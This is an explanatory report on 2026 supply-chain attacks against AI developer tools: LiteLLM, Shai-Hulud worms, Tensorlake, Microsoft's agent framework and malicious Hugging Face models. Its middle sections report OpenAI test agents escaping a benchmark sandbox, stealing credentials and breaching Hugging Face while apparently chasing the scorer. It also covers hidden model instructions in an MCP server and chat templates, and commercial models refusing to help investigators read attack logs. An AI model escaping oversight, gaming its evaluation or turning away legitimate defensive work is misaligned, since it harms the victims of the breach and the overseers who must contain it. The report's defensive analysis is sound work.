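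The stealer collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, Git credentials and saved browser logins. It also looked for the login files of the AI coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. On gateway servers, it tried to read the provider keys in LiteLLM's own database. Researchers cautioned that this code shows what the attacker wanted and does not prove success against any particular gateway. The backdoor checked a file on GitHub every hour for an address from which to download more code. The file was empty when Socket looked at it on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later.

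Wiz saw the attacker using stolen Amazon credentials the same day. The attacker took keys from build machines and Kubernetes servers and tested whether they gave access to AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's model service. Wiz linked these tests to LLMjacking. According to Help Net Security, they started about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, while Martin counts the same interval from the upload to PyPI. In a few cases the attacker also listed the account's users, roles and access keys, which suggests the attacker wanted more than free model access.

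A company that waited until the next working day to rotate its keys was therefore probably too late. According to Martin, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release by 26 October, and the attacker was unidentified. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, but nothing published so far ties them to the October attack.

### The first explanation and the corrected one

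At 20:30 UTC on 21 October, about nine hours after the release, LiteLLM announced that it believed it had identified the attack chain. Staff had found an unexpected user account with an innocuous name in an internal LiteLLM gateway that anyone on the internet could reach. LiteLLM believed the attacker had entered this gateway, probably through a recently patched flaw, and copied the engineers' GitHub tokens from its logs.

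The company also had an explanation for how the tokens got there. It had observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes includes the user's GitHub command-line token in the body of a response. A gateway that logs response bodies then stores the token.

All of this was reasonable at the time. LiteLLM had just fixed the critical flaw of 6 October, which let an outsider who could reach an enterprise gateway become its administrator. In March, shortly before TeamPCP's attack, LiteLLM had also reported a bug that could write customers' API keys into its gateway's logs.

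Jensen and Wang's analysis replaced this explanation on 23 October. The owner's token came from the agent platform, which the attacker had entered with the leaked master key, and the other two came from the build pipeline. LiteLLM left the first post online with a notice that parts of it were inaccurate or incomplete. News reports from the first days, including Help Net Security's, contain the earlier explanation, so anyone using the case to plan defences should check which explanation a source uses. The warning about Claude Code may still be worth acting on, because any company that logs its coding agents' traffic could be storing tokens without knowing it.

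The two explanations require different fixes. Someone who trusted the first would have patched the gateway, cleaned its logs and revoked three GitHub tokens. The master key would still have opened the agent platform, and the attacker could have used it to steal any new token LiteLLM stored there. Aqua Security's incomplete rotation had left attackers a similar way back into Trivy in March.

LiteLLM avoided this because its containment did not depend on either explanation. It blocked new uploads to its public registries, assumed the attacker had every token, key and authenticator in the company, and began revoking all of them on every internal system and at every vendor. As soon as staff suspected the GitHub accounts, they removed every account from the organisation except one they were confident was safe, which they temporarily made an owner.

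Removing the members was a good choice early on, when nobody knew which tokens existed. A personal token has its user's rights, so once a user is out of the organisation, none of their tokens can change its repositories, even those nobody has found yet. Development largely stopped as a result, but by 23 October LiteLLM was confident it could safely issue a release that day.

Other responders should decide what to revoke based on what the attacker could have reached, and only later investigate how the attacker got in. Users of the malicious version likewise had to replace every credential on the affected machine, whichever explanation was right.

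Responders also need records that the attacker can't delete. In October, the attacker used one of the three accounts to erase the release's workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

On 30 October LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which explained why the hardening after March had not prevented the attack and what the company would do differently. Some other changes that autumn dealt with the pressure on the release team. On 2 November LiteLLM announced a new release cadence and a trial of long-term support versions, which should reduce the need for hurried backports if customers adopt them. A permanent private registry for urgent fixes followed on 12 November. On 23 November the company reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped harden LiteLLM and that fixes were coming.

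On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the stored key that signed its container images, because an attacker with a copy could have signed further images outside the pipeline. In mid-November it moved to keyless signing through Sigstore, so there is no longer a long-lived signing key to steal.

Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October release. LiteLLM's release notes of 4 December, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), include a command that checks whether an image's signature came from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. The attacker had taken over that release process, so an image like the malicious 1.107.0 would probably pass. Users could also check which source repository the build used, which would have exposed the lookalike. But an attacker with an owner's token could instead put the malicious code in the genuine repository.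 The check would then pass, and the only protection would be that more people might notice the code.

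## Credential-stealing packages for AI developers: Tensorlake and Microsoft's agent framework

In March, TeamPCP used credentials stolen through Trivy to break into LiteLLM and other projects one after another. A worm automates this by stealing a victim's publishing access and using it to release infected versions of the victim's own packages. In 2026 such worms reached several companies that make tools for AI developers, including Tensorlake, which provides isolated environments for running AI agents. In November a credential stealer also got into Microsoft's toolkit for building agents.

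Probably few people downloaded either malicious package, but both cases complicate the advice drawn from the LiteLLM attacks to revoke every exposed credential as fast as possible. For a Tensorlake victim, revoking a token could have triggered file deletion. For users of Microsoft's package, replacing every stored secret would not have cancelled the new identity tokens that the malware tried to obtain.

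### How a package spreads itself

An infection usually starts when a developer or a build pipeline installs a poisoned npm package and an install script runs the malware. The malware searches the machine for credentials. If it finds a token that can publish to npm, it looks up every package the token covers, adds a copy of itself to each and releases new versions. The process repeats on every machine where one of those versions is installed. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) points out that the attacker has nothing more to do after the first infection.

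Elastic, a security company, ran an August 2026 version of the worm in a test environment and found that it spread only with tokens that had write access and could publish without two-factor authentication. npm's planned ban on direct publishing with such tokens should stop the worm from spreading this way.

Attackers will still be able to spread malicious packages through build pipelines. The worm that hit TanStack's JavaScript libraries in May 2026 published packages using the project's own pipeline identity, and the security company JFrog found that it then tried to do the same with any other packages it could reach.

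Most developers can't publish anything that many people install, so most infections steal keys but don't spread. The worm spreads when it infects a maintainer's laptop or a release pipeline.

### The Shai-Hulud family

The best-known worms of this type are called Shai-Hulud. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, they first appeared in September 2025 and returned in November and December with code that wiped data.

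| Date | Target | How the attackers got in | Confirmed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2026 | SAP | A stolen credential | 4 npm packages |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack, Mistral AI, UiPath and others | A poisoned cache in TanStack's build pipeline | About 170 npm packages and 2 on PyPI |
| 4 August 2026 ("ChainDrop") | Keyv, a JavaScript storage library, and others | A maintainer's GitHub account | At least 384 npm packages |
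| 8 October 2026 | Tensorlake | Malicious commits under a maintainer's name | 1 version of 1 npm package |

In February 2026 Socket also found a similar worm in 19 npm packages, some with names like "claud-code" that developers could mistake for the real package. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), the worm collected API keys for nine AI model providers. It also added a malicious MCP server to the settings of coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. The server's tools carried hidden instructions for the model to read the user's SSH and cloud keys, so the coding assistant would have gathered them for the attacker.

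The May wave compromised TanStack even though, according to Endor Labs, the project had two-factor authentication on every maintainer account, trusted publishing and signed attestations. The poisoned cache lay unused for about eight hours until a maintainer merged a routine change. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) calls the malware the first documented npm worm to publish malicious packages with valid attestations.

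The total of 170 npm packages comes from the research group OpenSourceMalware. Fewer publishers than that lost control of their releases, because some had many packages in the total. TanStack accounted for 42 of the packages, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), and the automation company UiPath for 65, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*.

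Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, lost control of all three of its npm packages and its Python package. Companies use these packages to call Mistral's models, so the machines that have them installed usually also hold a Mistral API key. Tom's Hardware, citing Microsoft's analysis, reported that the malicious Python version ran when a program imported it on Linux and downloaded a file named after Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library. Because the code ran on import, blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

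TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the May wave. A day later, copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, so anyone can now use it, and the code alone no longer identifies the attacker. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in early September the security company Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. The payload had passed npm's malware scan.

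ChainDrop spread furthest. The attacker took over the GitHub account of Keyv's maintainer and added malicious code, which the project's own pipeline built and published, according to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud*. Endor Labs (2026) verified 1,136 malicious versions on the first day and expected to find more. ChainDrop looked up its control server's address in an Ethereum smart contract. The attacker could change the address with a single transaction, so domain blocklists were of little use.

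On 23 September a different worm appeared on both npm and PyPI, in two packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. The worm could publish to either registry, so a token stolen from a Python developer could in principle lead to infected JavaScript packages. But according to Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, researchers confirmed infections only in MemTensor's own packages. There is therefore no evidence that the worm spread from them by itself.

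The MemTensor malware ran when someone used the software, so disabling install scripts did not stop it. The attackers had added code to MemTensor's release workflows that captured its npm and PyPI tokens just before publication. As with LiteLLM in October, trusted publishing might not have helped, because the attackers could edit the release workflow.

### What the malware searches for

In early August GitGuardian found that a recent Shai-Hulud variant checked 469 locations for credentials, up from 189 in earlier variants, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026). The locations include developer environments, build tools, cloud configurations and the settings of AI tools. The total doesn't show how many of the locations belong to AI tools. It also doesn't measure how much the worm steals, because any one machine has only some of the files.

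The lists of targets from individual attacks suggest that AI credentials are a regular but fairly small part of what attackers look for. The Tensorlake malware looked for npm, GitHub, Amazon and Kubernetes credentials, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and messaging data. It also took settings and MCP files, which often hold credentials for MCP servers, from the AI coding tools Claude, Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf and Zed.

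The malware in Microsoft's package collected any environment variable whose name contained words such as "KEY", "TOKEN" or "SECRET", according to ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*. That includes the API keys of nearly every model provider, so AI keys are exposed even when a list of targeted credentials barely mentions them.

### Tensorlake: malware outside the sandbox

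Tensorlake runs AI agents and the code they write in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do. Developers control the service through a software development kit (SDK) installed on their own machines. On 8 October 2026 an attacker released a malicious version of the npm SDK, 0.5.144. Its install script ran directly on the developer's laptop or build machine, outside the sandbox's protection, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026).

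Someone added the malicious code to the main branch of Tensorlake's public repository under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October, and the project's own workflow published the release the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). An alert on unreviewed changes to the main branch would have given Tensorlake about a day to react.

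Researchers spotted the release about 11 minutes after publication, and npm later removed it. The SDK averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or just over one a minute, so perhaps a dozen people or build machines had fetched it by then. Those using version 12 of npm's installer with its default settings would not have run the install script.

Uninstalling the SDK didn't necessarily remove the malware. The malware wrote settings for Claude Code and the editor VS Code into any repository it could reach, so that it ran again when someone opened the project in either program. A colleague who had never installed Tensorlake could therefore be infected by opening a shared project.

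### Did the worm produce valid attestations?

The evidence for this is Socket's remark, quoted in The Hacker News, that the worm "builds Sigstore provenance" when it republishes a victim's packages. The remark describes what the worm can do to its next victims, but doesn't establish that version 0.5.144 itself carried an attestation.

The malicious package may well have had a provenance attestation, because the project's own workflow published it. A month earlier, on 9 September, an attacker released a malicious version of dforge-mcp, an MCP server on npm, with a valid attestation that correctly named the attacker's commit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports CloudSEK's finding that the attacker could already push code to the project's main branch and changed the release workflow so that any push started a release.

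An attestation for the malicious Tensorlake release would also have been accurate. It would have listed the genuine repository and workflow and a commit that contained malware, so checking it would not have protected anyone who trusted the repository.

### When revoking first does harm

The Tensorlake malware left a monitor running on the victim's machine that regularly checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim revoked the token, the monitor ran more code supplied by the attacker. According to The Hacker News, this code was probably destructive, and Mishcon de Reya describes it as designed to wipe the victim's home directory. In the May wave the deletion was built in, and the monitor erased the home directory as soon as GitHub rejected the token, according to Borecraft (2026).

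The threat helps the attacker even if it is never carried out, because a victim who is afraid to revoke a token leaves it working. Revoking a token is dangerous only if a monitor watching that token is still running on an infected machine. A temporary build machine that the pipeline has already destroyed has no monitor left, so responders can revoke its tokens immediately.

The Tensorlake monitor checked only GitHub, so revoking npm tokens and cloud keys should not have triggered it, but this may not be true of other worms. The February worm contained a wiping routine designed to run if it lost access to both GitHub and npm, although its developers had disabled the routine.

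Another reason to deal with the machine first is that the May malware kept watching for GitHub tokens and sent any it found to the attacker, so it would also have stolen a replacement token created on an infected machine.

But waiting gives the attacker time to use the stolen credentials. After LiteLLM's second compromise, on 21 October, the attacker tested stolen Amazon keys the same day. Mishcon de Reya advises replacing credentials once the affected machines have been "isolated and investigated", but an investigation can take days. Borecraft's advice to disable the monitor and then revoke the credentials is better. If a team can't find the monitor quickly, shutting the machine down also stops it but destroys any evidence held only in memory.

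### Microsoft's agent-framework: a second release after quarantine

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of its Python package, 1.26.1, on PyPI. Like LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March and 1.107.0 in October, it ran whenever Python started. It also loaded Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit worked normally.

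PyPI quarantined the release after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The new version hid the malware better and searched for more credentials.

Quarantining a release does not disable the credential that published it. The security company OX reported that version 1.26.2 came from the official account associated with Microsoft's project. According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, PyPI then quarantined the publisher too. If a registry finds a malicious release from an established project, it would be safer to block all the project's uploads until the owners know how the attacker got in.

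Nobody has explained publicly how that happened here, and ENTER.CO reports no link to a known campaign. Microsoft had lost control of another Python package, durabletask, in May. According to StepSecurity, the package had more than 400,000 downloads a month, and an attacker with stolen publishing credentials uploaded three malicious versions directly to PyPI within 35 minutes. Microsoft may have left a credential exposed since then, but the attacks could also be unrelated.

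The malicious versions of the toolkit were available for only about 39 minutes. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads from the usual hourly rate, and the same rate over the full 39 minutes gives about 190. The actual number is probably lower, because some users pin an older version. News reports often mention the toolkit's nearly 200,000 downloads a month instead, and *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, in the Finnish magazine ETN, called the attack large-scale.

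A lock file that already named 1.26.0, the last clean version, would have protected its users, although IT-Administrator writes that lock files would not have helped because the releases came from the real publisher. Waiting a day before installing new releases would also have avoided both malicious versions.

Microsoft made some repositories private while it investigated, as Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reported. The toolkit's source repository was still closed at the end of November, according to ETN, and Microsoft could not say when it would reopen. The company told affected developers to rebuild their environments and replace every credential the malware could have accessed.

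### When rotating is not enough

The malware looked for stored secrets, which can be rotated or revoked, in credential files and the environment variables of up to 300 other running programs. But it also requested new tokens from cloud services.

Cloud providers let a machine prove its identity without a password. A server in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can have a managed identity, which lets programs on the server request a token from Azure and use it to reach other services. Azure issues the token because the request comes from that server. A build pipeline can request an identity token in a similar way, as it does for trusted publishing. Malware on the machine can make the same requests.

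The malware tried to get tokens for Azure's management interface, secrets store, file storage and AI services, among others. It also requested identity tokens from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, and version 1.26.2 added requests to GitHub Actions. StepSecurity cautioned that the code only attempts these requests and that nobody has confirmed any service issued a token, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*. Each affected organisation has to check its own logs for issued tokens.

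Replacing stored passwords and keys has no effect on such a token, because the token never depended on them. It works until it expires, and malware that is still running can request another.

Rotating every stored credential covers what the thief could have taken from a laptop that could not request tokens. If the malware ran on a machine that could, such as a server with a managed identity or a pipeline job with permission to obtain an identity token, the team also has to check what that machine's identity could do. StepSecurity advises reviewing the pipeline's permission to request tokens, the outside identities that the cloud account accepts, and the roles attached to each managed identity. Narrowing a role limits what a stolen token can do, even if the team doesn't know whether one was taken.

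Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential". He recommends installing packages from an internal store of approved versions, deleting build environments after each job, making credentials expire within an hour and blocking outgoing connections to unapproved addresses. He thinks a compromised package would then have very little to steal and nowhere to send it.

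This is good advice, but the last two measures are weaker against worms than Paulsen suggests. The May worm used its stolen identity to publish packages during the build, so a one-hour expiry time would not have stopped it. Blocking unapproved addresses would have stopped the malware in Microsoft's package, which sent everything to a public service for testing web requests. But the Tensorlake malware could fall back on uploading stolen data to a public GitHub repository, and most build pipelines need access to GitHub.

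## The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. The attacker, acting as a user, had uploaded a dataset containing malicious code, which the company's own servers processed. In the attacks on LiteLLM, Tensorlake and Microsoft's toolkit, malicious code had instead travelled from a supplier to its users.

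According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an uploaded dataset exploited two weaknesses in the system that processes uploads to run code in one of its programs. The attacker then took over the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model powered the agents or who had started them. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had broken out of an internal test.

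### Why a dataset can act like code

A dataset on a model hub is a folder that can contain, besides the data, a configuration that tells software which files to read and how, or a script that prepares the data. Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets so that the site can show the first rows and let people search them. To do that, the servers have to follow the uploader's instructions, and an uploader can write instructions that do something other than load the data.

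One of the two weaknesses involved HDF5, a format for scientific data in which a file can point to data stored elsewhere. The malicious dataset pointed to files on Hugging Face's own server, and the software returned their contents as rows of the dataset. Hugging Face checked such pointers against a list of permitted web addresses, but the check did not cover local files, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. This gave the attacker the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained secrets and tokens.

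The other weakness involved a template, a text with placeholders that software fills in. The template language can evaluate small expressions inside a placeholder. Hugging Face had not restricted what those expressions could do, so an expression hidden in a dataset's configuration could run any command on the worker.

Hugging Face first described both weaknesses as ways to run code. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the HDF5 route only returned files. Stopping uploads from running code would therefore not have been enough to protect the hub's secrets, because the worker had access to them.

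Processing an upload is much like using pip to build a stranger's package from source. In both cases, an outsider's instructions run on the host's machine, with whatever credentials are on it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that dataset pipelines get the same security scrutiny as build hooks, "which is almost none".

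A hub is more exposed than most companies' build pipelines because it accepts work from anyone who can upload, while a company's staff choose most of what their pipeline runs. The security company Rapid7 recommends isolating processing workers from surrounding systems and not giving them broad access to cloud credentials or cluster tokens. Someone who takes over one worker then gets little else. Rapid7 also suggests watching for dataset jobs that read environment variables or contact secret stores, which they ordinarily have no reason to do.

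### From one worker to several clusters

The agents needed accounts that could publish datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, one of them found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, checked that they allowed publishing and shared them with other agents. Like the master key that was later used to access LiteLLM's agent platform, these credentials had leaked and still worked.

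The first malicious dataset was uploaded on 11 July. The agents went from running code on a single worker to gaining administrator access in several clusters in under 13 hours, and eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

Much of that speed came from ordinary mistakes in how Hugging Face had set up its accounts. A credential for a shared internal connector had full administrator rights because of a provisioning error, noze reports. The agents also picked up a key to the company's private network that let them reach 181 devices. noze argues that the chain "broke on identities, not on code", which is fair for this second half of the attack. The agents first got in through unknown software flaws, and the misconfigured accounts then determined how far they could go.

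The agents also took the key that Hugging Face used to sign internal identity tokens, which let them issue valid tokens themselves. Responders therefore have to replace the signing key as well as revoke stolen tokens.

### A test that escaped through a package store

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already available to customers, took part.

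The test machines had no direct internet access. They installed packages through OpenAI's own copy of JFrog Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. Eric Paulsen of Coder recommends a similar internal store as a defense against credential stealers. But a store that fetches packages has to reach the internet, and OpenAI's became what Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls "an Internet path" when the agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them use it for their own requests.

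OpenAI had already dealt with one break-in to the same system. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, and over two days they removed the credential the test machines shared and blocked the flawed paths. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. The repair fixed the flaw OpenAI knew about, but agents could still reach Artifactory and look for others.

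From 9 July the agents also tried a supply chain attack on OpenAI itself. They got Artifactory to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one, so any machine that requested the trusted image could have received theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine received it.

Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, but that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI set the terms of that investigation and limited it to one week of events, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

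The security writer Schneier asked in August why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. California has since filed a civil suit, which NBC News reported and SGGP summarised in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The state accuses OpenAI of deliberately testing risky models in an insecure environment. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public.

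### Detection, containment and stolen keys

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it credits this system with connecting the signals that exposed the intrusion. But noze reports that several monitoring tools raised alerts during the attack and that Hugging Face did not treat them as serious enough, so nobody connected them in time. The agents entered production on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. Its announced fixes include an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

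The number of events also made detection harder. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The agents passed commands and stolen data through public services, including datasets on Hugging Face, instead of their own server, so a blocklist of suspicious addresses would have found little.

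Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised servers and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. It revoked and rotated the credentials it knew the attacker had reached, and began replacing others as a precaution. It brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement, and advised all users to rotate their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

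Hugging Face did all this before it knew who the attacker was. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

Revocation proved useful again in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation, decoded more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from a public link-shortening service. Some contained Hugging Face keys that had been online for over two months. Hugging Face had not known about the links, but it had revoked the keys in July.

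### Models that refused to read the attack logs

Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models to work out what the agents had done. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said the company had tried several models, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

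The team turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released it about a month earlier (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, work that it says would usually take days.

The work also affected containment, because the agents had split up, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team later recovered by decoding this traffic. Revoking only what that search found would have left most of those credentials working. Revoking every credential the attacker could reach, as LiteLLM did in October, avoids that problem but takes much longer on a network this large.

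SANS, which trains security staff, considers the refusals a more important lesson than the break-in. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

Providers also offer vetted security teams access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, only after the attack. Joining such a programme before an incident should reduce refusals, though the logs and any live credentials in them would still go to an outside company.

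### What the agents reached

| Part of Hugging Face | Findings |
|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted apps) | No evidence of tampering |
| Customer content | The agents read five datasets that appear to be connected with the benchmarks |
| Customer records | The agents read operational data about searches on the dataset server |
| Container images and published packages | The files match the expected hashes |
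| Private source code | The agents downloaded four repositories and could write to some source code |

Accounts appear to differ on whether the agents changed source code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. According to OpenAI, the agents changed a private repository, proposed the change in a draft pull request and set off the build pipeline, which ran a small program that sent out a network signal. The pull request never led to a merge or a release, and the branch no longer exists. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only commits and branches that still existed. The evidence supports the claim that nothing malicious reached users, but not the broader claim that the agents changed nothing.

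### What tampering with public models would have meant

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as reported in Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face. Someone who could replace files on the hub could have used some model formats to run code on every machine that loaded the altered model, and to steal credentials as the LiteLLM malware did.

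Changing only a model's weights would have been harder to detect. The file would contain no malware for a scanner to find, but the model might, for example, write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appeared in a request. Rohit Valia, chief executive of Tumeryk, told SC Media that organisations should test models for changes in behaviour. Such tests are worth running, but they catch a hidden trigger only if they happen to include it.

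Most users would have had little reason to suspect the altered model, because it would have come from the real publisher's page, usually without a signature to check. Anyone who had not pinned a version would have received it at the next download. Restoring the original on the hub would not have fixed copies that people had already downloaded or models built from them.

The agents had no use for any of this because they were after a benchmark. Their attempt to swap a container image at OpenAI suggests they would have tampered with files on the hub too if it had helped them. A criminal group with the same access would probably have looked for the publishing credentials first, as TeamPCP did in March. Attackers can also reach the hub's users without breaking in, by uploading harmful models from their own accounts.

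## Malicious model repositories on Hugging Face

Several campaigns in 2026 targeted Hugging Face users from the attackers' own accounts, using different methods to turn a download into running code.

### How a model download can run code

The oldest way to hide malicious code in a model uses pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call almost any Python function. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, long saved model weights this way, so loading weights from an untrusted source could run malicious code.

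Hugging Face checks uploaded pickles with Picklescan. The security company ReversingLabs points out that Picklescan looks for a fixed list of dangerous functions, so attackers can use ones that aren't on the list. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle that opened a remote connection to the attacker. It was online for three days in March and had 108 downloads. When researchers found it, every scanner on the hub had either passed it or not yet examined it.

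Attackers can also use a model's custom loading code. A model with an unusual design may need its own Python files, which Hugging Face's Transformers library runs only if the developer turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found GitHub projects that turned it on in the same command that loaded a model with a published security warning.

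An attacker can also put an ordinary script next to the weights, with instructions to run it. This attack does not require a flaw in any model format.

Chat templates are a less obvious means of attack. People who run models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, which work with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Most GGUF models are quantised, meaning their weights are rounded to save space (50 to 75 per cent, according to Pillar Security). The file also holds a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. A malicious template can add instructions to that text without showing them in the chat window.

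Programs like llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The hidden instructions instead make the model produce a command, which a person or an AI agent has to run.

### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors files store only arrays of numbers and a description of their shapes, so loading one doesn't run any code from it. Düzgün notes that the loader also rejects a file whose declared contents don't fill it exactly, which stops attackers from appending a program. The GGUF format has no such check.

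The protection from safetensors covers only the weights file. A safetensors model can still come with custom loading code, a malicious script or a poisoned chat template in a separate file. Someone can also train harmful behaviour into the weights themselves.

### The fake Privacy Filter

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released in April. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, kept the link to its real documentation, and added an instruction to run a script from the repository.

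The script printed fake training output and then fetched a command from a public text-sharing service, so the attackers could change the malware without editing the repository. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and saved server logins. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently. The attack did not use the model weights, so a rule allowing only safetensors would not have stopped it.

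The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence is strong for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. HiddenLayer gives no similar evidence for the downloads, although attackers who faked one number would probably fake the other. Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* turns the download count into "more than 240,000 computers", which HiddenLayer's report doesn't support. Only Windows users who ran the script were at risk, and HiddenLayer doesn't say how many machines were infected.

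The same attackers had probably been active since at least 24 April, when another account uploaded six models with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. One of the servers involved had also hosted malware that reported to a control server known from a fake npm package, so HiddenLayer thinks the model and package campaigns may be linked. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, found that a malicious npm package was already storing both its programs and its victims' data on the hub.

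### An agent that stole its own keys

On 24 November a new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent was ARTEX, a tool for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

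The repository combined custom loading code, two malicious pickle files and a chat template written to bypass the template engine's restrictions. Up-to-date software would have stopped most of this, because PyTorch has blocked code in pickle files by default since version 2.6 and Transformers runs templates in a sandbox. But the custom code would still have worked against anyone who had agreed to trust it, and some model servers run templates without a sandbox.

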